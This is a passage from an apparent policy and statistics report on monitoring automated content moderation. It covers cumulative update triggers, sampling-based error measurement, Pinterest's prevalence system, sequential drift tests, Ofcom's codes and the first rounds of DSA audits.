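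The comparison with medicine is limited because drug sellers change their posts to avoid detection and platforms may redefine violations after an election, while the appearance and definition of a stroke are more stable. A moderation plan should therefore expire after a fixed period, perhaps a year, even if every update has stayed within its limits. The plan would also lack the FDA's independent review unless an outside body agreed to check it. A platform that approves its own plan could set the limits to allow whatever its next few updates require.

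### Forty small updates

Limits on individual updates leave another gap. Suppose a classifier starts the year with a recall of 90%, and the platform makes forty updates, each of which costs 0.3 percentage points of recall. Its policy requires a new assessment after any update that costs more than 1 point. No update comes close, so nobody reassesses the system. By the end of the year it has lost

40 × 0.3 = 12 points

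and recall is down to 78%. If 5,000 in every million posts break the rules, the system now misses 1,100 of them instead of 500.

The policy failed because it compared each version only with the one before. Write R₀ for recall at the last assessment and Rₖ for recall after k updates. The total loss after n updates is the sum of the individual losses:

R₀ − Rₙ = (R₀ − R₁) + (R₁ − R₂) + … + (Rₙ₋₁ − Rₙ)

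If each of n updates may cause a loss of up to d points, the total loss can reach n × d. A limit of 1 point per update would allow a loss of 40 points over forty updates. To keep the total within 3 points, the platform would have to limit each update to a loss of 3/40, or 0.075 points, which it could hardly measure. It would need roughly 77,000 labelled violations in each of two separate random samples, one for the old version and one for the new, to distinguish even a loss of 0.3 points from chance. It would need fewer if it tested both versions on the same posts.

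A cumulative trigger compares the current version with a fixed baseline instead. The platform reassesses when

R₀ − Rₖ > D

where D is the largest total loss it will accept without a new assessment. With D set at 3 points, the tenth update brings the loss to exactly 3 points and the eleventh to 3.3, which triggers a reassessment. This is also easier to measure, since a loss of 3 points needs only about a hundredth as many labelled posts as a loss of 0.3.

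Medical device regulation offers a precedent. In slides on modified devices, the FDA tells manufacturers to assess simultaneous changes both separately and together, and to compare the modified device with the most recently cleared version. For the AI Act, CERRE suggests that regulators consider periodic checks of whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification.

The platform should apply the trigger separately to recall and to the false-positive rate in each language where it has enough labelled posts, so that a gain in one measure or language cannot offset a loss in another.

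The baseline can also fall with each reassessment. If the reassessment after the eleventh update accepts the lower recall of 86.7% as the new baseline, later declines are measured from there. Forty updates then lead to three reassessments, and recall still ends the year at 78%. To prevent this, the platform can set a minimum recall, such as 85%, that applies whatever the latest assessment concluded. It should also lower the baseline only for a stated reason, such as a decision to accept more missed violations in return for fewer wrongful removals.

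### The cost of reassessing too often

A stricter trigger catches a decline sooner but creates more work. The next table uses the same forty updates and assumes each reassessment takes six weeks of staff time and resets the baseline. The last column gives the extra violations missed per million posts, compared with the baseline, by the time the trigger applies or the year ends.

| Largest loss allowed (D) | First reassessment | Reassessments in the year | Staff time | Extra violations missed |
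|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: reassess after every update | 1st update | 40 | 240 weeks | 15 |
| 1 point | 4th update | 10 | 60 weeks | 60 |
| 3 points | 11th update | 3 | 18 weeks | 165 |
| 6 points | 21st update | 1 | 6 weeks | 315 |
| No cumulative trigger | Never | 0 | 0 | 600 |

The right choice depends on how serious the harm is. A platform might reasonably accept 315 extra missed posts per million for mild spam, but even 60 may be far too many for child sexual abuse material.

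Besides taking staff time, assessing every update would delay fixes. If each one had to wait six weeks for approval, a fix for a new code word among drug sellers would arrive after they had moved on to another. Engineers might also combine many changes into one release to reduce the number of assessments, which would make it harder to work out which change had caused a problem. People who have to approve forty assessments a year may stop reading them closely. CERRE warns that too broad a definition of substantial modification could discourage companies from improving their systems. Its corporate members have an interest in that conclusion, but the concern is reasonable, because an outdated classifier also makes mistakes.

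A platform can avoid much of this burden by assessing updates in stages. It can run a short automated test on every update, have a person review any that fail, and reserve the full assessment for changes outside the plan or beyond the cumulative limit. Urgent repairs need an exception that lets staff act first and assess the change within a few days. For example, if Meta had been required to finish an assessment before unblocking #AlAqsa, the harm would have lasted longer.

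## How to measure a moderation system while it runs

A rule that requires a new assessment after a 3-point loss of recall is useful only if the platform can measure the system's recall. The system's logs record its decisions but not whether they were right, so staff have to judge a sample of posts again and compare their answers with the system's.

### A weekly measurement, step by step

The platform that removes drug sales might do this every week. Its staff first choose what to sample. A random sample of views shows how much rule-breaking content users see, but it leaves out posts that the system removed before anyone saw them. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes samples from before moderation, which reflect what people upload, from samples from after it, which reflect what users see. To measure both how often the system wrongly removes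 posts and how often it wrongly leaves them up, the platform needs posts from before moderation, so it has to keep copies of removed posts until someone has labelled them.

People then label each sampled post under the current rule, without seeing the system's score or decision. A labeller who knows the system removed a post may look for a reason to agree. Mixing removed posts with others in one queue helps prevent this. Labellers also need to see the post's context.

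The next step is to calculate the error rates. In the earlier example, the system removes 4,400 of a million posts and leaves up 995,600. Labellers check 1,100 of the removed posts and find that 1,000 broke the rules. Precision is about 91%, so about 4,000 of the 4,400 removals were correct.

Recall also depends on the violations among the posts that the system left up, so labellers check 10,000 of those and find 10:

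Missed violations ≈ 995,600 × 10 / 10,000 ≈ 1,000

Recall ≈ 4,000 / (4,000 + 1,000) = 80%

The precision figure is more reliable than the recall figure, even though labellers checked nine times as many posts to estimate recall. Precision is accurate to within about 2 percentage points. The recall figure depends on only 10 violations, and chance could have produced 5 or 18 instead, so recall could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 89%.

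Staff then break the results down by language and topic and compare each figure with its baseline from the last full assessment. If a figure has changed more than chance would explain, someone with the authority to restore the previous model has to find out why.

### What the labels cost

The number of labels needed to estimate a prevalence p to within a margin d, at 95% confidence, is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

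For a prevalence of 0.1% and a margin of 0.02 percentage points, this gives

n = 1.96² × 0.001 × 0.999 / 0.0002² ≈ 96,000

At one minute per label, that is 1,600 hours of work. Measuring prevalence equally well in each of the EU's 24 official languages would take about 2.3 million labels, or 38,000 hours. The formula doesn't include the number of posts in a language, so Maltese needs about as many labels as German unless the platform has so few Maltese posts that staff could check most of them.

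Measuring precision takes far fewer labels than measuring recall. Estimating a precision of 91% to within 2 percentage points takes about 790 labels per language, or 19,000 for all 24 languages. A platform that measures only what its labeling budget allows will therefore know much more about its wrongful removals than about the violations it misses.

A smaller sample may contain no violations. *Uncertainty Estimation For Community Standards Violation In Online Social Networks* (2020) deals with very rare violations, between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 of the posts that remain after automated removal. On many days, labellers find none. The paper recommends reporting an upper bound on prevalence instead of a single estimate. For example, if labellers find no violations in a random sample of 5,000 posts, reporting zero would be misleading because the true prevalence could still be as high as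 about 0.07%.

### Sampling more of the riskiest posts

A platform can reduce the cost by using its classifier's scores to choose which posts to label. Suppose that 1% of posts have high scores and that this group contains 80% of the violations. Staff label a much larger share of that group than of the rest:

| | High scores | All other posts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of posts | 1% | 99% |
| Share of the group that breaks the rules | 8% | 0.02% |
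| Posts labelled | 4,400 | 22,700 |
| Violations found | About 350 | About 5 |

About 1.3% of the labelled posts break the rules, which is 13 times the true prevalence. To correct for this, staff weight each group by its share of all posts:

0.01 × 8% + 0.99 × 0.02% ≈ 0.1%

This method, called stratified sampling, gives the same margin of 0.02 points with about 27,000 labels instead of 96,000. For 24 languages, it takes about 650,000 labels instead of 2.3 million. Staff need the fewest labels when they divide them among the groups in proportion to each group's size multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of the group that breaks the rules.

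Most of the labels still go to posts with low scores, where labellers find almost nothing. Violations that the classifier doesn't recognise, such as posts that use a new code word for a drug, can only be found there. If staff skipped the low-scoring posts, the estimate would fall to 0.08% and leave out the classifier's worst mistakes.

The method also saves fewer labels where the classifier is weak. If the high-scoring group contained only 40% of the violations, the platform would need about 67,000 labels for the same margin. Accurate measurement therefore takes the most labels in the languages where the system is most likely to fail.

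### How Pinterest measures prevalence

Pinterest has used a more refined version of this method every day for over a year. As Dobi and colleagues explain, the chance that a post enters the day's sample is proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score from the company's safety models. A small constant added to the score ensures that even the safest-looking post has some chance of selection. A language model then labels the sample, and Pinterest estimates the share of views that went to violating posts as

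prevalence = Σ (Cᵢ × Yᵢ / pᵢ) / Σ (Cᵢ / pᵢ)

Here Cᵢ is the number of views of sampled post i, Yᵢ is 1 if the post breaks the policy and 0 if it doesn't, and pᵢ is the probability of drawing that post. Dividing by pᵢ corrects for the uneven sampling. If two posts have equal views but one was ten times as likely to be drawn, that one counts a tenth as much.

In three policy areas, sampling by both views and risk scores found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone, with the same number of labels. In a simulation, using the risk scores narrowed the margin of error by about 46%. Achieving that without the scores would take more than three times as many labels. Relying too heavily on the scores made the estimate less precise. Raising them to the fourth power made the margin 2.9 times wider than with ordinary scores, because a few posts that were unlikely to be sampled carried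 very large weights.

The researchers also simulated an outdated safety model by making its scores less informative. The margin of error grew by up to 63%, but the estimates stayed correct on average. So the platform can still use an outdated model to choose the sample, as long as people or another model supply the labels.

In the configurations it describes, Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each policy area. It can detect a change of 5% to 6.5% in a weekly average, relative to its usual level. A larger change alerts an employee on call. Staff can also break down the same sample by country, content age or the part of the app where users saw the content.

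Pinterest keeps the prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders can check the method but not the results. The system also measures only harmful content that users saw. A platform needs a separate sample of removed posts to find out how many it removed by mistake.

### When the labels are wrong

Labellers often disagree, and the usual measure of agreement, the percentage of posts they label the same way, can hide this. Suppose two people each mark 10 of 1,000 posts as violations, but only 5 posts are marked by both. They agree on 990 posts, or 99%, because nearly all the posts are obviously harmless. But they agree on only 5 of the 15 posts that either of them marked. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, is about 0.5 in this example, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

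Prevalence in this sample is 0.5% if both labellers must find a violation and 1.5% if one is enough. A third labeller can break ties, but the platform should still publish both figures, since a large gap between them may mean the rule is unclear.

Even rare mistakes can distort the result when violations are rare. If labellers recognise a share r of true violations and wrongly mark a share f of harmless posts, then

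measured prevalence = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

where θ is the true prevalence. With a true prevalence of 0.1%, r = 90% and f = 0.1%, the result is 0.19%, almost double the truth. One mistake per thousand harmless posts is enough to cause this. Missing a tenth of the violations lowers the result by only 0.01 points.

If the platform knows both error rates, it can correct the estimate with a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

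θ = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

But a small mistake in f leads to a large mistake in the answer. If the platform thought that f was 0.15% when it was 0.1%, the "corrected" prevalence would be 0.04%, less than half the true figure. To measure f accurately, experts have to check many harmless posts. Dobi and colleagues therefore prefer to monitor the labelling errors and apply the correction only when they are large enough to matter.

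Language models make labelling much cheaper. At Pinterest, they reduced the cost per label by about 95%, which would make even a sample of 96,000 affordable. But more labels reduce only sampling error, and don't correct for a model that consistently misreads a policy. Dobi and colleagues found that, in many policy areas, differences in how labellers apply the policy and changes in the mix of topics affect the daily figures more than sampling error does.

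Pinterest compared several language models with a single trained reviewer, using labels from policy experts as the correct answers. In one policy area, the models' recall ranged from 14 points below the reviewer's to 4 points above it. A platform that switched from one of these models to another could see its measured prevalence rise or fall even though users' experience hadn't changed. A majority vote of three model labels did better, with an F1 score within 2 points of the reviewer's in both areas tested. The single reviewer also made errors, and a majority vote of three people scored about 3 points higher. Newer models may label more accurately, but a platform still has to check each one before using it for measurement.

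Another risk is using the same language model to moderate posts and label the sample. A model that doesn't recognise a new insult will leave the post up and later label it as harmless. The platform will then measure a high recall because it doesn't count the post as a miss. Pinterest keeps its labelling model separate from the models that enforce its rules, and sends a random part of each sample to human reviewers. Separate models may still miss the same posts if they learned from similar data, so human review remains necessary.

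### Why weekly tests raise false alarms

Once the platform has a reliable weekly figure, it has to decide when a change is large enough to investigate. A common statistical test has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed. If the platform runs 52 independent tests in a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%

A platform should expect two or three false alarms a year, or about 62 if it tests 24 languages separately. Staff who investigate dozens of false alarms may start to ignore real ones.

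The platform could use a stricter test each week. If each test has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year falls to about 5%. But staff would have to decide in advance how many tests to run, and couldn't safely add another after a worrying news story. Separate weekly tests also don't combine data across weeks, so they can miss a gradual decline like the one caused by the forty small updates.

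### A test that stays valid however often staff look

A sequential test solves both problems by combining all the evidence so far and allowing for repeated looks. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, developed such a test for machine-learning models in use. It raises an alarm at the first look k for which

Lₖ > U₀ + ε

U₀ is a cautious upper estimate of the error rate at the baseline. Lₖ is a cautious lower estimate of the average error rate since monitoring began, and ε is the increase the platform will tolerate. An alarm therefore means that the average error rate has very probably risen by more than ε, after allowing for chance in both measurements.

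The lower estimate has to be reliable at every look, not just at one chosen in advance. A simple formula that achieves this is

Lₖ = x̄ₖ − √( ln(k(k + 1) / δ) / (2nₖ) )

where nₖ is the number of posts labelled by look k, x̄ₖ is the share of those posts on which the system was wrong, and δ is the chance that Lₖ is ever too high. The term k(k + 1) divides δ among the looks. The first look uses half of it, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth, and so on. These fractions never add up to more than 1, so the total chance stays below δ even if staff keep looking forever. The baseline estimate U₀ has its own small chance of being too low, and the overall chance of a false alarm is at most the sum of the two.

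For example, a platform finds at the baseline that 9% of 10,000 removals were mistakes. It then labels 1,000 new removals every week and tolerates no increase in the error rate (ε = 0). The table shows when the alarm would sound if the error rate rose at the start of monitoring and the weekly samples matched the true rate.

| Chance of ever raising a false alarm | Alarm if errors rise to 12% | Alarm if errors rise to 14% |
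|---|---|---|
| At most 20% | Week 10 | Week 1 |
| At most 5% | Week 18 | Week 3 |
| At most 1% | Week 33 | Week 4 |

A stricter limit on false alarms delays the detection of real problems, especially small ones. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a good monitor as one that detects harmful changes as quickly as possible while keeping false alarms below a fixed limit. The formula above is simple but cautious, and a tighter one would shorten the delays. The platform can also shorten them by labeling more posts each week, or by accepting more false alarms for serious harms than for spam.

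The test is slow to detect a failure that follows a long period of good performance, because the good weeks keep the average down. With the 5% limit, a jump to 14% after 30 normal weeks would go unnoticed for another 28 weeks. One remedy that Podkopaev and Ramdas describe is to start a new test at regular intervals and respond to the first alarm. A test started in the week of the jump would again detect it after about 3 weeks.

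In exchange, the platform can no longer set a fixed limit on the chance of ever having a false alarm, because every new test could produce one. Instead, it gets a minimum average time until the first false alarm. If a new test starts every week and each has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, that average is at least 40 weeks, provided the baseline estimate is right.

Such a test can detect rising errors whatever their cause. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), which extends the method to models that adapt during use, makes no assumptions about how the data have changed. However, an alarm does not show the cause, so staff still have to look for it.

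Pinterest first checks the labels by relabelling the same sampled posts and sending those that most affected the estimate to policy experts. If the labelling model was at fault, Pinterest corrects the figures for the affected days. Checking the labels first makes sense because labelling mistakes tend to raise the estimate when prevalence is low, so an apparent rise may not be real. If the labels are right, the platform can run its fixed test set to see whether the system has changed, and check whether a single viral post explains the rise.

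### What appeals can and can't show

Appeals often arrive sooner than the results of a sequential test, and users aren't paid to file them. But the people who appeal are not a random sample of those affected. Many users, like Jane, the activist in Nahmias and Perel's example, have good reasons not to appeal.

Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts in each of two languages:

| | First language | Second language |
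|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 1,000 (10%) | 500 (5%) |
| Share of wrongly affected users who appeal | 10% | 40% |
| Appeals from these users | 100 | 200 |
| Removals reversed (80% of those appeals) | 80 | 160 |
| Reversals as a share of all removals | 0.8% | 1.6% |

Judging by reversals, the system seems to make twice as many mistakes in the second language, when it really makes half as many. The result could also change over time without any change in accuracy, for instance if the platform made the appeal button less visible. The reversals themselves may be unreliable, since the reviewers who decide appeals can make the same mistakes as the system.

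User reports have a similar bias for posts that the platform leaves up. Dobi and colleagues found that reports confirmed by Pinterest were only weakly correlated with prevalence. They note that many harms go unreported, partly because some users look for the harmful content and don't want to report it.

Appeals are still useful as a warning. If 30 users of one dialect successfully appeal over the same word in a day, staff should investigate even if the weekly sample contains no post with that word. A fall in appeals is much weaker evidence of improvement, because users may have given up appealing.

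A platform can also include appeals in a proper estimate by treating them as a separate group. For example, users appeal 300 of 10,000 removals. Staff label all 300 again and find 150 mistakes. They then label a random 1,000 of the other 9,700 and find 60 mistakes, or 6%. The overall share of wrongful removals is

(150 + 9,700 × 0.06) / 10,000 ≈ 7.3%

The platform might have used appeals alone to report an error rate of 1.5% of all removals or 50% of appealed removals, but neither figure is the true error rate.

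### What Ofcom asks platforms to measure

In the UK, Ofcom publishes codes of practice that recommend ways for platforms to meet their duties under the Online Safety Act. A platform that doesn't follow the codes has to meet those duties in some other way. In its draft consolidated code for services where users share content, Ofcom recommends that large platforms, and those with several serious risks, set targets for the speed and accuracy of their moderation decisions and measure their performance against them. The draft sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't specify how to measure accuracy.

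Under the code, platforms should also establish, as far as their data allow, how often particular kinds of illegal content occur. They should use this baseline to spot unusual increases and report them regularly to their most senior governance body. This resembles the baseline comparison described above, but a platform doesn't have to use a random sample and could rely on user reports, which are biased.

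The rules on hash matching are more detailed. They cover certain services with a risk of child sexual abuse images or of intimate images shared without consent. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, the amendments on intimate images took effect on 30 September 2026. In both cases, the platform should:

- strike an "appropriate balance between precision and recall", taking into account the risk on its service and the share of matches that are mistakes;
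- review the technology's performance and this balance at least every six months;
- keep a written record of how it chose the balance and what it changed after each review;
- have people check an appropriate proportion of the matches.

For child abuse images, the platform also has to consider the risk of reporting innocent users to the police. It should record how many matches people checked and how many were false. Complaints from users whose content it removed are a biased signal, but the platform can sensibly use them to help decide how much human checking is appropriate, as long as it also checks matches that nobody complained about.

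These figures cover only content that the software detected, so they can show precision but not recall, even though the platform is supposed to balance the two. A six-month interval is reasonable for matching known files, which changes little between updates, but it would be far too long for a classifier that can get worse within weeks.

That difference will soon matter more, because the regulator Ofcom recommended in its *Statement* (2026) of 16 November that certain platforms use technology that can detect child abuse images nobody has identified before. Hash matching can't do this, so those platforms will need tools that judge new images. The new measures face 40 days of parliamentary scrutiny and come into force 21 days after Ofcom issues them, according to the minister's statement to Parliament, *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026). Martin (2026) reports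 in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* that they will come into force in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. The duty to detect new images will apply only to content that users share publicly.

Ofcom had also proposed automatic detection of fraud but has dropped it for now. Martin quotes the regulator as having "a high degree of confidence" only in tools for detecting child abuse images. Ofcom plans to consult on other harms next spring. This caution makes sense, because judging fraud depends more on context than judging images of child abuse.

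Smith (2025), in *Ofcom’s proactive technology measures*, criticised the original proposals for describing a process for evaluating and configuring the technology without setting concrete limits on its performance. Smith, who writes about internet law, argued that European human rights law requires rules that lead to the removal of speech to be clear and certain. A platform that has to strike an "appropriate balance" can't easily tell whether it has done so, and neither can a user whose post it removes.

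Requiring a single number would also cause problems. Precision depends on how common illegal content is, so the same software might easily reach a 90% minimum on a service full of illegal content and be unable to reach it on one with very little. Ofcom could instead set rules for the measurement, such as a random sample of both detected and undetected content, a stated margin of error and separate results for each language. Platforms could then still choose their own thresholds, but their claims about accuracy would be easier to check.

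Under a different part of the Act, Ofcom can order a platform to use particular software against child abuse or terrorism content, but only if the software has been accredited against minimum standards of accuracy set by the government. According to Martin, the standards came into force in September and Ofcom has not announced any accredited tool. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that Ofcom favoured accreditation through audits and rejected mandatory independent testing. Accreditation by either method comes before Ofcom orders a particular platform to use the tool, so the platform would still have to measure how often the tool is wrong on its own users' posts.

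## What independent audits have tested so far

Article 37 of the DSA requires yearly audits of very large platforms, adding an outside check on what they report about themselves. Auditors have completed two full rounds, and platforms have begun to publish the third. Auditors have found many late or incomplete notices to users, but they have learned very little about how often moderation systems make mistakes.

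### From the contract to the platform's reply

The European Commission adopted the detailed rules in October 2023 as Delegated Regulation 2024/436. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) analyses these rules and the first nineteen audits.

The platform starts by choosing an auditor. It can't choose a firm that has sold it other services in the previous twelve months, or keep the same firm for more than ten years in a row. The fee can't depend on the audit's result. Auditors need expertise in risk management and in the technology, though several organisations can combine theirs. The platform and the auditor then sign a contract that sets out which obligations the auditor will examine, what access it will have and when it will finish. They attach this contract to the final report.

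Next, the platform gives the auditor access to its documents, data, computer systems, premises and staff. It also explains how it interprets vague terms in the law. According to Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Facebook's audit showed that the company considers an answer to a user's complaint "timely" if it comes within 72 hours.

The auditor can then examine the platform's controls, such as the approval steps and quality checks that should prevent violations. It can also test outcomes directly, for instance by sampling moderation decisions and checking whether each followed the required procedure. The platform may not interfere with the choice of sample, and the auditor must justify the sample's size.

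Under Article 10(5) of the regulation, auditors must always analyse the evidence on whether a platform complies, including evidence about its algorithms. They have to run tests, such as measurements or experiments, only if they still have "reasonable doubts" after that analysis. An auditor who accepts a platform's account of its moderation classifier can therefore finish the audit without measuring any error rates. Holznagel points out that this is only a minimum, so auditors may test algorithms even when they have no doubts. Outside evidence, such as a regulator's report, can also give them reason to doubt.

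For each obligation, the auditor's conclusion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor who can't reach a conclusion with reasonable assurance issues a *disclaimer of opinion* and must explain why.

If the overall opinion isn't positive, the platform has one month to respond with an audit implementation report. It can reject the auditor's recommendations, but it must justify each refusal and describe what it will do instead to comply.

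### Results of the first three rounds

Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, by Albert's count. X hired FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia hired Holistic AI, a smaller specialist firm. Platforms published these audits at the end of 2024. They published the second round, which covered 23 services, a year later.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the conclusions on individual obligations:

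| Conclusion | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinions look much worse, because a single failed obligation makes an overall opinion negative. In the second round, 19 of the 23 services received a negative opinion. Only Stripchat, a pornography site, received a fully positive one. Snapchat's was positive with comments, and Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion.

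KPMG audits some of these platforms itself, so it has an interest in showing that audits lead to improvement. Platforms may well have improved, but the percentage of positive conclusions could have risen even if they hadn't. KPMG's percentages add up to 100%, so they leave out every obligation on which the auditor reached no conclusion. Suppose auditors examine 100 obligations and reach 72 positive conclusions, 17 positive with comments and 11 negative. If nothing changes the next year except that they decline to reach a conclusion on six of the obligations that had failed, 77% of the remaining 94 conclusions are positive and only 5% are negative. KPMG's totals don't show how much of the actual change came from such omissions. Four of the services were also new to the second round, which may have affected the percentages.

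The results for individual duties are more informative. The table shows the share of negative conclusions for some of the duties most relevant to moderation.

| Duty | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people who report content what the platform decided and how to contest it | 15% | 43% |
| Handle those reports promptly, carefully and objectively | 36% | 14% |
| Give users a statement of reasons when restricting their content | 26% | 5% |
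| Tell users the outcome of their complaints | 15% | 24% |
| Give priority to reports from trusted flaggers, organisations with recognised expertise | 0% | 23% |
| Publish a complete report on moderation | 31% | 22% |

The second round covered only about 21 platforms, so each one accounts for roughly 5 percentage points, but nine failed the first duty, which is too many to dismiss as noise. Auditors found that notices arrived late, left out ways to contest a decision or never arrived. Someone who reports a threat and hears nothing back doesn't know that there is a decision to contest.

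A platform can send every notice on time and still remove the wrong posts. Auditors found that some platforms had left accuracy figures for their automated tools out of their published reports. This finding does not show how accurate the tools were.

Audit conclusions can also change sharply from one year to the next. Wikipedia had no negative conclusions in the first round and the highest share of any service in the second. KPMG's counting method may have exaggerated the change, because Wikipedia's auditor gave one conclusion for each article of the law and KPMG counted it once for every obligation in that article.

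Platforms began publishing the third round of audits in late 2026. According to *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article in KPMG's magazine *Compact*, auditors in this round would examine commitments under the EU's code of conduct on disinformation for the first time. They could also use the Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting children as a benchmark. Scott and Jahangir reported on 1 December that some documents were still missing, so it is too early to count the conclusions. They found that FTI Consulting had rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. FTI rejected Pornhub's argument that checking every visitor's age would drive people to less safe sites.

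The Commission added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit to its list of very large services in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Services added in 2024 had their first audits due in 2025, so these three will probably publish theirs in 2027.

### What the auditors examined

Albert reviewed all nineteen first-round reports and found that, on risk assessment, auditors mostly checked procedures. They checked whether the platform had a documented process, had matched each risk with a countermeasure, and had paperwork that met the law's formal requirements. In its audit of YouTube, EY inspected the criteria the company used to score the likelihood and severity of each risk. Holznagel couldn't tell whether EY had questioned those criteria or made any judgement of its own about the risks.

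Checking a platform's documentation has some value, because a platform with no record of how it assessed a risk probably didn't assess it well. But a well-documented assessment can still be wrong, and an auditor who reads only the documentation is unlikely to notice.

In its report on YouTube, EY gives no "form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". Holznagel found similar statements in EY's other audits, in KPMG's audit of TikTok and in Deloitte's audit of LinkedIn. A positive audit is therefore not evidence that a moderation model is accurate. EY explained that algorithms may not always work as intended and may repeat the biases of the people who programmed them. Holznagel sees this as a reason to test them. The auditors' caution is understandable, since a firm that vouched for a classifier could not know how it would behave after the next retraining.

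The auditors checked some outcomes, usually in small samples. Sekwenz and colleagues found that EY typically examined 25 items when there were more than 250, and at least 15 more if it found a problem. Deloitte tested 16 notices at the fashion retailer Zalando.

Twenty-five items can be enough to show whether software sends a receipt for every report, because such software tends to work either nearly always or hardly ever. But 25 items are far too few to measure moderation errors. If 9% of a platform's removals were mistakes, about one in ten samples of 25 removals would contain no mistakes. A sample of 25 would also include only about one post for each official EU language.

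Sekwenz and colleagues propose that auditors instead draw samples of content for each risk and have at least two people judge every item, with a team of experts settling disagreements. This would show whether the platform's decisions were right as well as whether it had followed its procedure. But it would cost far more, particularly if auditors did it in every language.

### Different tests for the same rule

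Auditors also interpreted the same obligations differently. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok on three sets of rules about recommendations and advertising. One rule requires platforms to let users choose among the available ways of ranking their recommendations.

| Service | Auditor | What the auditor checked |
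|---|---|---|
| YouTube | EY | Whether recommendations changed after a user changed the settings |
| Facebook and Instagram | EY | Whether the settings existed and were easy to reach |
| TikTok | KPMG | Whether the settings worked throughout the audit period, which it could not establish |

A setting that had no effect could have passed the check at Facebook but not the one at YouTube. KPMG said it could not get enough evidence to assess all the changes TikTok made to its recommender systems during the period. Auditors of a moderation system would face the same difficulty, since its models and thresholds also change during the year.

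According to Solarova and colleagues, TikTok's auditor reached less favourable conclusions where it admitted such limits. YouTube's auditor, EY, gave a positive conclusion on the claim that YouTube could tell minors from adults with reasonable accuracy, but published neither a method nor an accuracy figure. Readers who compare only the conclusions will rank the platform with the more candid auditor lower.

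The study covers only four audits and no rules specific to moderation. The researchers saw only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential versions may describe more thorough tests. The researchers recommend keeping conventional audits for questions such as governance and security, and adding tests with simulated users to observe how the algorithms behave.

The inconsistency comes partly from the lack of agreed criteria. EY agreed in its contract with Meta not to give opinions on how to interpret the law. For each obligation, EY used the DSA's wording as its criterion and added Meta's own definition if there was one. Holznagel found no case in the Facebook audit where EY called a definition inadequate. If Meta defined a duty too loosely, EY could therefore confirm that Facebook met that definition without checking whether it met the law.

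Auditors showed the same deference on the rule that features likely to have a "critical impact" must be assessed before launch. Albert found at least three first-round audits that recommended clearer internal policies on when this rule applies: KPMG's of AliExpress, Deloitte's of Booking.com and EY's of Google Search. The auditors suggested training staff to recognise such features, but none of the three said that a particular feature should have been assessed before launch, which would have required them to decide what "critical impact" means.

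A year later, according to KPMG, most platforms had a general framework for assessing risks, but auditors were still asking for better documentation of how platforms assessed new products. The advice is sensible, if limited, because a clear policy would let the next auditor check whether the platform had followed it.

### When the Commission is already investigating

In the first round, EY issued disclaimers, meaning it reached no conclusion, on 14 of the provisions that apply to Facebook, because the Commission was investigating the company. Eight of these provisions concern moderation, including the rules on reports of illegal content, statements of reasons and complaints. Albert counted four platforms that received disclaimers on assessing and reducing systemic risks: AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

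These disclaimers follow the advice of the European Contact Group, a coalition of large accounting firms. It told auditors that they should often avoid reaching a conclusion about an obligation the Commission is investigating. It said the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor hasn't seen. Albert sees another, unstated reason, which is that the firm could face legal or professional challenges if the Commission later disagreed with its auditor.

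Auditors also have the more general defence that nobody has told them what counts as compliance. During the consultation on the delegated regulation, major audit firms warned that letting each auditor set its own criteria would make results hard to compare and could weaken auditors' independence. The Commission left the criteria open anyway so that good practice could develop.

Zornetta criticizes the audits but largely agrees with the firms on this point. Reasonable assurance requires an auditor to affirm that information is materially correct. Under the weaker standard of limited assurance, an auditor states only that it has found no evidence of a material error. Auditors have rarely applied reasonable assurance to a company's internal practices, even in environmental and social reporting, where the systems are simpler.

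Holznagel rejects the disclaimers because Article 37 makes no exception for obligations under investigation. Auditors can remove sensitive information from the public version of a report, and EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully. An investigation also seems a good reason to have the "reasonable doubts" that require an auditor to test an algorithm, but in practice it has led auditors to reach no conclusion.

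The argument about missing evidence is weak, because auditors never see everything and reasonable assurance doesn't require certainty. The lack of benchmarks is a more serious problem. The DSA doesn't specify how many wrongful removals a platform may make before it breaks the law, so two competent auditors could look at the same error rate and disagree about whether the platform complied. But an auditor could still measure and publish the rate, reporting, for example, that 60 of the 1,000 removals it checked were mistakes, and leave the Commission to decide whether that was lawful. This would also reduce the auditor's liability, since a later legal decision wouldn't contradict a count of errors.

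Auditors continued to issue disclaimers instead of conclusions in the second round. According to KPMG's figures, they reached no conclusion on the main duties to assess and reduce systemic risks for about one service in six. Investigations and appeals can take years, and the disputed obligations could go without an audit conclusion throughout. Albert noted in December 2025 that the Commission had not formally said whether it accepts these disclaimers.

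### X changes its auditor

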